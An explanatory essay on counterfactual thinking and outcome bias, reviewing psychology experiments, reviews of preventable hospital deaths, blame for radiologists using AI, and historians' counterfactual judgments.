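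Kahneman and Miller suggest that the changes people find easiest to imagine can distort how they assign blame. People describing a violent crime often take the attacker's behaviour for granted and focus on the victim, which makes it easier to imagine the victim acting differently. They may then hold her responsible because she could have avoided the attack, even though a change in the attacker's behaviour would have prevented it at least as surely.

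Counterfactual thoughts also influence beliefs about what was normal. Xie and Beck told 120 people about characters who had or had not expressed counterfactual thoughts, and asked them to infer what had happened to each. People tended to infer that the characters who thought "if only" had experienced the exceptional event. This is a reasonable inference in conversation, since speakers usually have a reason to mention an alternative. So merely asking what would have happened if a doctor had chosen another drug may suggest that the choice was unusual.

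### How plausible people find an imagined event

In seven studies with 6,405 people, reported in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) asked people directly how plausible they found alternatives to past events. The more closely people thought an imagined world resembled the actual one, the more plausible they found the event they were imagining.

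This is closer to judging a counterfactual claim than regret is, but whether an event could plausibly have happened is a separate question from what would have followed if it had. It is hardly plausible that Mr Jones would have gone home by helicopter, but if he had, the truck would have missed him. It is plausible that the man in the other story would have skipped his drink, but on the timings above, that would not have helped his wife.

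The simulation heuristic implies that an alternative should seem more plausible if it is easier to imagine. Missed flights appear to fit this. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017) describe the usual explanation, which is that catching the plane seems more plausible for the man who just missed it because people can simulate it more easily. Other results are harder to explain this way. In *Coming to Grips With the Past*, De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) found that alternatives came to seem less plausible when people imagined them repeatedly, although practice might be expected to make them easier to picture and therefore more believable.

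Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard (2026), in *Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty*, concluded more generally that how hard an alternative was to simulate did not determine how plausible people found it. In an earlier conference paper, *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts*, the same researchers reported that plausibility also influences which alternatives people think of, and in what order, more than difficulty does. Ease may still matter in short stories about strangers, where people have less other information to use. But these findings make it risky to assume that people find the alternatives they imagine most easily the most believable.

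People can also reason quite well about hidden causes. In *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility*, a 2023 conference paper, people learned about the diet of a fictional animal and answered questions such as how much it could plausibly have eaten on a day when it ate one berry. When the amount eaten was a clue to an underlying cause, people inferred the likely state of that cause and used it in their answers, which were very close to a mathematical model's predictions. For example, if eating only one berry is a sign that food was scarce that day, a feast is not a plausible alternative. Inferring the cause from what happened resembles abduction, the first step of Pearl's procedure.

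These studies measure plausibility without being able to check it against the truth, which would take a world that researchers could run again.

### Why it may help to imagine what is normal

Some psychologists and philosophers see the preference for normal alternatives as a sensible use of limited imagination. The entry *Counterfactual Thinking* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people who hear a counterfactual statement typically picture only the real situation and one alternative to it. If people can picture so few possibilities, it makes sense for them to picture things that often happen.

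Lucas and Kemp turned a similar idea into a model in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015). In an imagined world, each background feature has some probability *s* of staying as it really was. Otherwise it takes a fresh value, drawn according to how often each value normally occurs:

*Chance of a value in the imagined world = s × (1 if it is the actual value, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × its normal frequency*

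Suppose Mr Jones takes the shore road on 10% of days and his regular route on the rest, and *s* is 0.5. If he took the shore road, the chance of imagining him on his regular route is 0.5 × 90% = 45%. If he took his regular route, the chance of imagining him on the shore road is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. An exception is therefore nine times as likely to be changed as a routine. The model produces the downhill preference without a rule against uphill changes, because normal values come up more often. The students' preference was weaker (33 against 8), but the percentages for Mr Jones's habits are invented.

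A related model explains why people single out some causes over others. In *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017), Icard, Kominsky and Knobe propose that people sometimes imagine the factor absent, to see whether the outcome disappears, and sometimes imagine it present, to see whether the outcome follows. How often they do each depends on how normal the factor is. If *p* is the probability of imagining the factor present, its strength as a cause is:

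*(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency*

Necessity is the chance that the outcome would not happen if the factor were absent and everything else stayed the same. Sufficiency is the chance that the outcome would happen if the factor were present and everything else varied as it normally does.

Suppose a fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, in a place where oxygen is present 99% of the time and someone strikes a match 10% of the time. The match scores 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.999, and the oxygen scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109. People do usually blame the match, and matches are the better thing to control if the aim is to prevent fires. But "there would have been no fire without the oxygen" is just as true as the same claim about the match. Quillien and Lucas defend a similar view in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (2023), arguing that people pick as the cause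 the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across the alternatives they imagine.

This is a good defence of the preference when people are free to choose what to change, as the students were. A counterfactual question specifies the change, and the person answering has to decide what else stays the same, where a pull towards the normal can lead to mistakes. In the hospital example, the man's death lowered the chance that he was a strong patient from 1/2 to 1/6, so his chance of surviving without surgery was 30%. In Lucas and Kemp's model with *s* at 0.5, half of the imagined alternatives keep what the death revealed about him and the other half replace him with a typical new admission. The chance that he was strong goes back up to 1/3, and his chance of survival rises to 40%. Someone who reasoned like this would think the correct answer of 30% was too pessimistic.

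## The heart operation experiment and outcome bias

People who can easily imagine a better ending may also think worse of the decision that led to the bad one. In five experiments, Baron and Hershey tested whether a bad result lowers people's opinion of a decision even when they learn nothing from the result about how well the decision was made.

Their best-known case is about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has made him give up a job he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead with the operation. In one version it succeeds, and in another the man dies.

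Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical cases, including both of these, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. On average, they rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The second rating treats operating as about equal to not operating. Yet if the extra five years go to patients who survive the operation, operating offered a life expectancy of 92% × 15 = 13.8 years, compared with 10 years without it, as well as relief from pain.

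The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the matched pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. In the rest they gave both the same score, and many said they had simply remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The effects in the first four experiments were modest compared with the length of the scales:

| Experiment | People | What they rated | Average advantage of a good result | Share of the scale |
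|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case | 6–8% |
| 3 | 40 | Risky choices in money gambles, −30 to 30 | 9.9 | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 4 | 25 of the same people | The physician's future competence, 0 to 100 | 3.4 | 3% |

In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards on behalf of them both. Each of them would win $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown proportion of red cards. Students said whether they would let the classmate choose again, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. In one version, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and then the half-red deck. After two wins, 13 students became more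 willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The classmate switched decks in both cases but had better reason to in the losing one, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to leave it and a red card is a reason to stay. Students therefore had a good argument for rating the losing decision higher, but most of those whose opinion changed rated the winning decision higher.

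### What the judges knew

Baron and Hershey did not need to know the right rating for each decision, because it should have been the same for both versions. But this is true only if the result was the only extra information the students had compared with the decision-maker.

Medical stories make this hard to guarantee, because people expect doctors to know more than a short paragraph contains. In Experiment 1, the bias was larger when the physician made the decision (0.80) than when the patient did (0.48), which fits a suspicion that the physician knew more than the story said. The gambles in Experiment 3 left much less room for such suspicion, because the students learned that a fair roulette wheel settled every result and that the person choosing had no more information than they did. The bias still appeared, and it was larger relative to the scale than in any of the medical experiments.

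In Experiment 4, the physician only advised on the operation, and hospital staff whom the physician could not select carried it out, so the result could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. The researchers also asked the students whether results ought to count, and excluded the ratings of those who thought they should. One of these students explained that a good result shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions". A small bias remained among the other students, even in predictions of the physician's competence that were supposedly meant to help future patients choose a doctor.

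Baron and Hershey accept that some people may not have believed what they read about the decision-maker's information, but would still call the resulting judgment biased because those people had no good reason for disbelief. They also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. For example, a death might draw attention to the risk of dying. Students weighed the arguments differently after good and bad results when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had. The researchers could not explain this difference, and shifting attention accounts for only part of the bias.

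Doctors also show the bias when judging simple bets. In *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) asked 181 doctors and medical students to rate a friend who turns down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss. Across three pairs of bets, 86 gave higher ratings overall when the friend won, 86 showed no difference and 9 gave higher ratings when the friend lost. Senior doctors showed less bias than students. One pair had slightly different prizes by mistake, but Liaw and colleagues found that this had little effect on the results.

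### A replication with 692 people

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, having registered their main analyses in advance. Each person read only one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. These are the average ratings in both studies, on the same scale from −3 to 3:

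| Who decided | Study | Success | Failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Original | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Replication | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Original | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Replication | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The effect sizes in the replication were d = 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. Even after a failure, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of the scale. Neither study included participants who weren't told the outcome, so we can't tell how much of the difference in ratings comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

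The change of design probably explains some of the increase. The original students saw both versions, and someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it shows no bias. People who see only one version can't do this, and their task is closer to ordinary life, where a decision has only one result. Comparing effect sizes across the two designs can also mislead. When the same people rate both versions, researchers can divide the average gap between the two ratings by how much that gap varies from person to person, or by how much the ratings themselves vary. The first method gives d = 0.90 for the original experiment as a whole, which looks close to the replication's figures but was calculated differently. The 0.53 and 0.21 for the heart case use the variation in the ratings, so they are easier to compare.

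People in the replication also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they rated the decision, which may have focused their attention on the result. The original experiment had only 20 students, so its estimates were very imprecise. Large gaps can also appear when people rate both kinds of case. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, 409 people rated decisions 1.75 points higher on average after good results than after bad ones, a gap slightly larger than the typical spread of their ratings. The replication therefore gives strong evidence that the bias exists, but doesn't show that it is two or three times as large as the original experiment suggested.

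Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether results should count when people evaluate decisions. Only 44 people said that results definitely or probably should not count. Within this group, those who had read about a success still gave an average rating of 1.71, compared with 0.96 for those who had read about a failure (d = 0.64). This agrees with the original experiment, in which seven of the eight students who were asked said results should not count but showed the bias anyway.

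The 44 made up only about 6% of the sample, so they may be an unusual group. They also gave their opinion after rating the decision, so some people may have adjusted their principles to fit their rating. Oddly, nearly everyone else in the replication approved of counting results, while almost none of the eight students had. Some of them may have understood "the outcome" to include the risks the physician had to weigh beforehand, which should count.

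### Anaesthetists and matched injuries

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury. If the real patient had recovered, the patient in the second version was left with permanent damage, and vice versa. Without knowing the purpose of the study, 112 practising anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

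Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Experience in the field evidently did not prevent outcome bias in these reviewers, and the shift was large enough to change the verdict on many cases.

This is weaker evidence of an error than the roulette gambles, because case records leave things out. A reviewer might reasonably suspect that a patient with permanent brain damage went without oxygen for longer than one who recovered, and that someone was slow to notice. That suspicion would have been groundless in this study because the researchers had invented half of the injuries, but the anaesthetists couldn't have known that.

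### When judging by results makes sense

Suppose one in ten decisions to operate is careless, and that patients die after 30% of careless decisions and 10% of careful ones. Out of 100 decisions, 3 will be careless and end in death, and 9 will be careful and end in death. Learning that a patient died should therefore raise the chance that the decision was careless from 10% to 25%. The death is evidence of carelessness, but the decision was still probably careful. If a full record then shows that it was careful, the death no longer counts against it.

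Researchers have disagreed about how far this excuses judging by results. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised other studies for failing to establish that people who judge by results are biased. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply with the same main title, accused Hershey and Baron of a probabilistic version of a familiar fallacy: bad decisions lead to bad results, this result was bad, so the decision was bad. The argument doesn't prove that the decision was bad, but a bad result is still a reason to think a bad decision more likely whenever bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good ones do, as in the example above. Lipshitz also argued that psychologists can study how people judge by results without first settling whether they are wrong to do so. That is fair, but studies that leave the question open can't serve as evidence of a bias.

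Judging by results is most useful when the judge knows little about how someone made a decision, or when the decision-maker has a motive to lie about it. Baron and Hershey add that it can make sense to punish people more for worse results even when everyone knows what the decision-maker knew, because a simple rule sets a clearer precedent. But someone who follows that rule is deciding how much to punish, and may still think the decision was sound. Baron and Hershey suspect that people learn to judge by results in situations where it works, then apply the habit too widely.

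### How much depends on judged probability

Hindsight bias could cause part of outcome bias by making the risk look higher than it was. Kneer and Skoczeń tested this in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* with a story about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and a worker and his two children drown.

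The 169 people in the first experiment each read one ending. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, thought Ms Russel had less reason to rule it out, and rated her as more negligent and more to blame. After the researchers accounted for people's views of her reasons and negligence, the flood had no significant further effect on blame. But judged probability and negligence explained only about a third of the flood's effect on punishment, and the rest seemed to come directly from the deaths.

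In a second experiment, 84 people read both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% gave the two floods probabilities within five points of each other, and most people blamed the farmers equally. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that people who see only one ending misjudge the probability, and probably the blame, by their own standards. About half still assigned the farmers different punishments, so many people seem to believe that results should affect punishment. The effect on blame fell from d = 0.70 to 0.49 when people could compare the endings, which is the direction one would expect from the two heart studies.

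Statistical analyses like these can't prove that people revise the probability before they revise the blame. Someone who already blames Ms Russel may justify it by saying that the flood was likely. Judged probability also can't easily explain the results for the roulette gambles, because the students knew the exact odds and still gave higher ratings to winners. Pezzo (2018) compared three possible explanations of outcome bias in ratings of decisions and found that none of them accounted for most of it. Changes in judged probability probably matter a lot when the odds are vague, as with the river, and less when someone has stated them.

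### From a bad decision to a better alternative

All of these studies asked people to rate a decision or the person who made it, and none asked what would have happened if the other option had been chosen. The two questions can have different answers. The heart patient who died on the operating table would very probably have lived longer without the operation, although choosing it was reasonable. In another case in Experiment 1, a physician orders a test so inaccurate that the treatment should be the same whatever the result. Ordering it is a poor decision, but the patient would have done no better without it.

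The gambles in Experiment 3 come closer, because Baron and Hershey told the students what the rejected option would have paid. One man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Seta, Seta and colleagues (2015) also found that people thought less of profitable decisions when another option would have earned much more. These results show that knowing how the alternative would have turned out affects how people rate a decision. For counterfactual questions, the important effect would be the reverse, in which a bad result changes what people believe about the alternative.

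Some change in that belief is reasonable. A bad result is easier to beat, so learning of one should usually raise the chance that the other option would have gone better. In the hospital example, 9 of the 100 patients would die with surgery and live without it. The chance that a man would do better without surgery therefore rises from 9% to 30% once he has died, even though his chance of surviving without it falls. To find a bias, researchers need to ask how good the alternative would have been in itself, not just whether it would have beaten a bad result.

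Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, ran a similar test. In their main experiment, 235 people chose which painting in each pair to sell at auction, then learned which of their chosen paintings had made a profit. Later they learned that the rejected paintings had also been auctioned, and guessed whether each had made a profit. They guessed that it had 54% of the time when the chosen painting had failed to make a profit, but only 39% of the time when the chosen painting had succeeded. They were guessing the rejected painting's own result, not whether it did better than the chosen one, so a failure being easier to beat can't explain the difference.

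It may still have been a sensible guess. Nobody told these people how the results within a pair were related, and they might have assumed that each pair contained one good painting and one bad one. Ben-Artzi, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions*, mostly ruled out this kind of assumption in a card game with changing odds. In one version, 49 people answered quiz questions to make sure they understood that the cards' values were unrelated. When a card they had just rejected came up again beside a new one, they picked it 51% of the time if the card they had chosen instead had paid nothing, and 45% if that card had won. The main experiment, with 178 people, found a similar difference. But these choices were about the next round, and they need not involve any belief about what the rejected card would have paid. The researchers'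 best explanation is that people learn separately from choosing one card and from rejecting another, which doesn't require such a belief.

People can also overrate a lost alternative even without a bad result. *The One That Got Away* reports that people were more likely to feel regret when they never saw how a rejected option turned out than when they did, because they imagined it as better than it was. An option that someone almost picks from among many often looks good partly because of luck or error, and someone who never tries it can't find that out.

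Marciano-Romm, Romm and colleagues (2016) found evidence against a general bias. They studied choices in which the results of the two options were unrelated. People who saw the rejected option's result first took a good result as a bad sign for their own, and made irrational choices because of it. The effect disappeared when people saw their own result first and had to predict the alternative's. People face most counterfactual questions in this second order, since they know what happened and have to work out what would have happened instead.

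## Hospital reviews that ask whether the patient would have lived

Doctors who review hospital deaths judge whether the patient would have lived with better care, a question that experiments on outcome bias mostly left out. The reviewers are trained and answer on a fixed scale. In many studies several of them rate the same death, so researchers can measure how far they agree, although nobody can check whether their answers are true.

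*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) describes a review of 3,400 hospital deaths in England. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the patients' records, including nurses' notes, drug charts and test results. For each death, the reviewer first decided whether any problem in care, including a failure to act, had contributed to it. If so, the reviewer judged how likely it was that the patient could have avoided dying, since some patients were so ill that they would probably have died during that stay even without the problem. A death counted as avoidable if the reviewer put that chance above 50%, which happened in 3.6% of cases.

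This method is called structured implicit review. A form lists what reviewers should consider, but they apply their own standards. In their guideline for researchers, *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) still describe record review as the gold standard for research on medical error. They also ask researchers to say whether "preventable" means preventable in theory, under ideal conditions or in the actual circumstances. Otherwise, two reviewers may imagine different changes. For example, a patient might have survived if a specialist had been at the bedside all night, but not with the staff the hospital had.

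### Hayward and Hofer's 111 deaths

The best-known study of these judgments is *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), by the American doctors Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer. Hofer later helped to reanalyse the data, and *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) gives the details. The study began with 179 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The researchers excluded 68, nearly all of them deaths of patients who had advanced cancer or had come in for comfort care, which left 111. Deaths that followed possibly preventable harm were over-represented because the study was part of a larger project on abnormal laboratory results.

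Thirteen practising doctors completed 383 reviews after a day of training. Forty-nine deaths got only one review, while 14 got twelve or more. The doctors answered the question "Was patient death preventable by better quality of care?" on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". They also estimated the percentage chance that optimal care would have prevented the death. Half of these estimates were 5% or lower.

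The share of deaths that looked preventable depended heavily on the standard. The first two figures here come from Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) and the third from California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*:

| Standard | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6% |
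| Patient would have lived at least three months in good health | 0.5% |

The last figure, 0.5%, is so low partly because many of the patients were likely to die soon whatever the hospital did. For example, if better care would have given a patient a 40% chance of leaving hospital alive, and such a survivor had a 10% chance of three more months in good health, the combined chance is 4%. Hayward and Hofer also adjusted the figure for disagreement between reviewers. It must be an average of estimated chances, not a count of people whom better care would have saved, because 0.5% of 111 deaths is about half a patient.

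Newspapers used the study to attack a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which had estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. The newspapers put the number at 5,000 to 15,000. Lucian Leape, who had helped write the Institute's report, replied that the 6% figure was close to the 8% in an earlier study the Institute had relied on. Newspapers could therefore have reported the same reviews as confirming the Institute's higher estimate.

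Leape also argued in his reply, *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001), that an error matters just as much if the patient would have died soon anyway. That is a good reason to correct the error, but it has no bearing on how long the patient would have lived. His complaint about the sample is stronger, since 6% of 111 is only about seven patients. He also thought that no practising doctor could believe the 0.5% figure, but a later Canadian study found a similar one. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues had four doctors rate each of 480 deaths in Ottawa, and classed 31 as "possibly preventable". Only five of these, about 1% of all the deaths, were cases in which at least half the reviewers thought good care would probably have kept the patient alive for three months.

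### How far reviewers agree

California Healthline reported that in almost every case where one of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers blamed an error for a patient's death, most of the other reviewers disagreed. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that the supposed errors were mostly difficult decisions about very sick patients, and that many were differences of opinion, not blunders.

In the reanalysis, a single review had a reliability of about 0.23, meaning that about 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being stricter than others or from inconsistency between one review and the next. For a British set of 191 deaths, the reliability was 0.27. After removing the estimated noise, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that a typical reviewer would judge under 1% of deaths in either country more likely than not to have been preventable.

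Other researchers use kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Raw agreement can mislead when almost every answer is "no". In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners agreed on 92.9% of cases, but kappa was only 0.12. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement on about 92% of cases.

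Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of hospital deaths and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for agreement on preventability. Hogan and colleagues got 0.45, near the top of that range. A more recent study, *Trauma-related preventable death* (Mikdad, Hakkenbrak and colleagues, 2024), still found limited agreement when five outside specialists reviewed descriptions of 36 deaths from severe injuries in Amsterdam. Kappa was 0.47 for whether the injuries were survivable and 0.30 for whether the death was preventable. All five agreed on 15 deaths, and they called all 15 non-preventable. One specialist found 4 errors in the 36 cases and another found 37.

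Reviewers seem to agree more easily on what happened than on what could have been different. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee that read the same records twice was fairly consistent about whether care had harmed the patient, but much less consistent about whether the harm was preventable. In the prison study, the general practitioners often reported harm where the researchers saw poor care that had made no difference.

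### Why more reviewers do not remove a shared bias

If reviewers disagree because one overlooks a blood test and another is unusually strict, their errors partly cancel out in an average. When a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the reliability of an average of *n* reviews is:

*0.25n ÷ (1 + 0.25(n − 1))*

That gives 0.5 for three reviews and 0.8 for twelve. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use 0.8 as the standard for deciding whether a particular death was preventable, so a hospital would need about twelve doctors to read each record.

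Random errors can also inflate estimates of preventable deaths. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 deaths are preventable, and a reviewer recognises 21 of them but wrongly adds 39 (4%) of the other 970. The reviewer then reports 60 preventable deaths, twice the true number. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that even a majority vote of three reviewers can overstate the number by 50–100%. Using more reviewers or a statistical correction can fix this.

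Neither can fix an error that all the reviewers share. Suppose better care would have given a patient a 45% chance of survival. Each reviewer's estimate is typically off by 15 points in one direction or the other, and everyone also adds 10 points because they know the patient died. If the random errors follow a bell curve, panels of different sizes would do as follows:

| Reviewers | Typical random error in the average | Shared error | Chance that the average exceeds 50% |
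|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | 10 points | 63% |
| 9 | 5 points | 10 points | 84% |
| 25 | 3 points | 10 points | 95% |
| 100 | 1.5 points | 10 points | over 99.9% |

As a panel grows, its average settles at 55%, so it becomes more likely to reach the wrong verdict that the patient would probably have lived. Measures of agreement don't detect this error, because adding 10 points to every estimate leaves the differences between reviewers unchanged. A reliability of 0.8 means that the ratings closely follow the average reviewer's judgment, which may be wrong.

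Reviewers of hospital deaths know that the patient died. Kobewka and colleagues warn that this knowledge may have made their reviewers too ready to blame an error in care. Experiments on ratings of care support this concern. In Caplan's study, anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent, and later studies found similar shifts. In *Using case vignettes*, 191 clinicians gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of four cases, the exception being a case in which the care had been excellent. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored the same decisions at 5.25 out of 10 after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one.

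None of these experiments measured how knowing the outcome affects judgments of whether a patient would have lived. Researchers can hide the outcome when they ask how good the care was, but asking whether the death could have been prevented reveals that the patient died. As in the earlier surgery example, the death is also evidence of how ill the patient was, and should often lower the estimated chance that better care would have saved them.

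Shared bias could also make too few deaths look preventable. Leape suspected that many doctors wanted to show that medical errors were rarer than people claimed. In England, the share of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13. Hogan and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall was due to better care, because the later patients seemed sicker, the researchers had reworded the question, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues. Hindsight would raise the share judged avoidable and reluctance would lower it, but nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

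### The radiologist who would have seen the tumour

When a doctor diagnoses cancer, someone can look again at the patient's old scans. *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?* mentions reports that more than half of newly diagnosed lung cancer patients had abnormalities that were detectable on earlier images. But a radiologist doing an ordinary reading, without knowing there was a cancer to find, might not have noticed them.

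The difference matters in court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who has written widely on malpractice, on how hard it is to defend a radiologist who missed something that even jurors can see once someone points it out. In a case Berlin described in 2000, a radiologist missed a cancer. The defence argued that nobody could have read the image correctly without first knowing where the cancer was, and that radiologists who said they would have seen it were showing hindsight bias. The plaintiff won more than $800,000.

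Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that claims like this can decide whether a clinic uses AI to help read scans. They sort cases by whether the patient has cancer, what the radiologist concludes with the AI, and what she would have concluded without it. These are their invented figures, converted to 1,000 patients:

| | Radiologist reports cancer either way | Only with the AI | Only without the AI | Neither way |
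|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 patients without cancer | 90 | 70 | 90 | 550 |

The AI changes the result in the two middle columns. It leads the radiologist to find 25 cancers that she would have missed and to miss 10 that she would have found. It also causes 70 false alarms and prevents 90. Lehner and Yeo call the improvements "counterfactual hits" and the new errors "counterfactual misses". Overall, with the AI, the radiologist finds 160 cancers instead of 145 and has 20 fewer false alarms.

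Now suppose she has used the AI and missed a cancer. The chance that she would have found it by herself is 25%, because she would have found only 10 of the 40 cancers she misses with the AI. But she would have found 145 of all 200 cancers by herself, or 72.5%, so she might think she would probably have found this one. Relying on her usual success rate can therefore make her badly overconfident, even before hindsight makes the tumour look obvious.

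Clinics are also more likely to learn about the AI's failures than its successes, because a missed cancer often leads to an inquiry and a correct diagnosis seldom does. Lehner and Yeo assume that a clinic discovers 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it. In the example, it would learn of 8 of the 10 extra misses and probably none of the 25 extra finds. When they score the results for the clinic, they penalize each discovered miss heavily because the radiologist may be sued or accused of deferring to the AI. If only diagnostic accuracy counts, the clinic scores 0.18 per patient without the AI and 0.40 with it. Including blame and credit for the AI's influence lowers the score with the AI to 0.15, so the clinic is better off without it even though it helps patients.

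The result depends on the invented figures, but it shows how much a judgment of what would have happened can matter. If inquiries wrongly concluded that the radiologist would have found 20 of the 40 missed cancers by herself instead of 10, the expected penalty for those misses would double and the clinic's score with the AI would fall to about −0.09. How radiologists use the AI also matters. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, they accepted its confident reports of cancer but ignored its reports that a patient was clear, and the penalty from blame almost disappeared.

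Lehner and Yeo expect overconfident radiologists to overestimate how well they do without AI and, because of hindsight bias, to believe they would have avoided the AI's errors. The radiologists would therefore see too many counterfactual misses and too few counterfactual hits. Lehner and Yeo cite earlier research on experts' overconfidence and on hindsight bias in medicine, but they did not test their prediction on radiologists using AI.

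Lehner and Yeo's opening example depends on a similar claim. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's licence, although a report published shortly before had found that its cars had far fewer accidents than human drivers. Lehner and Yeo say that a human driver would not have dragged her. This is plausible, but they made the judgment after the event and offer no test of it.

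One recommendation for radiology is to collect data instead of asking experts to estimate how they would have done without the AI. One group of radiologists would read a set of scans with the AI, and a separate group would read the same scans without it, because nobody can forget the AI's advice after seeing it. This would show how often radiologists find a given tumour without help, but not whether a particular radiologist would have found it on the day.

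## Experts on history and the alternatives they accept

Researchers can show the same scans to more radiologists, but historians cannot rerun 1914 to see whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo that June. The answer depends on what caused the war, and most historians already have a view about that when they are asked.

In a forecasting class published by the online magazine Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasted two historians' attitudes to counterfactuals. The British historian E.H. Carr dismissed them as a parlour game and wanted historians to work out why events had to happen as they did, which Tetlock called "almost a prescription for hindsight bias". The American economic historian Robert Fogel thought that nobody could identify a cause without assuming something about what would have happened without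 it. Anyone who says that railways made America rich, for example, implies that it would have been poorer with only canals and wagons.

### Near misses that threaten a theory

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about claims that history had nearly taken a different course. One was that war would not have broken out in August 1914 if the archduke's driver had not given the assassin a second chance by taking a wrong turn. Other claims described how Germany could have come to dominate Europe, or how the Cold War could have turned nuclear.

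Experts tended to reject claims that undermined their own theories. Experts who believed in the balance of power, the theory that states band together against any country that threatens to dominate them, doubted that Germany had ever come close to domination. Those who believed that nuclear weapons reliably deter war doubted that the superpowers had nearly fought one. Political views had a similar influence on judgments about more controversial subjects. When Tetlock asked about Soviet history, liberals found it more plausible than conservatives did that the Soviet Union would have become milder if the Communist Party had removed Stalin early on.

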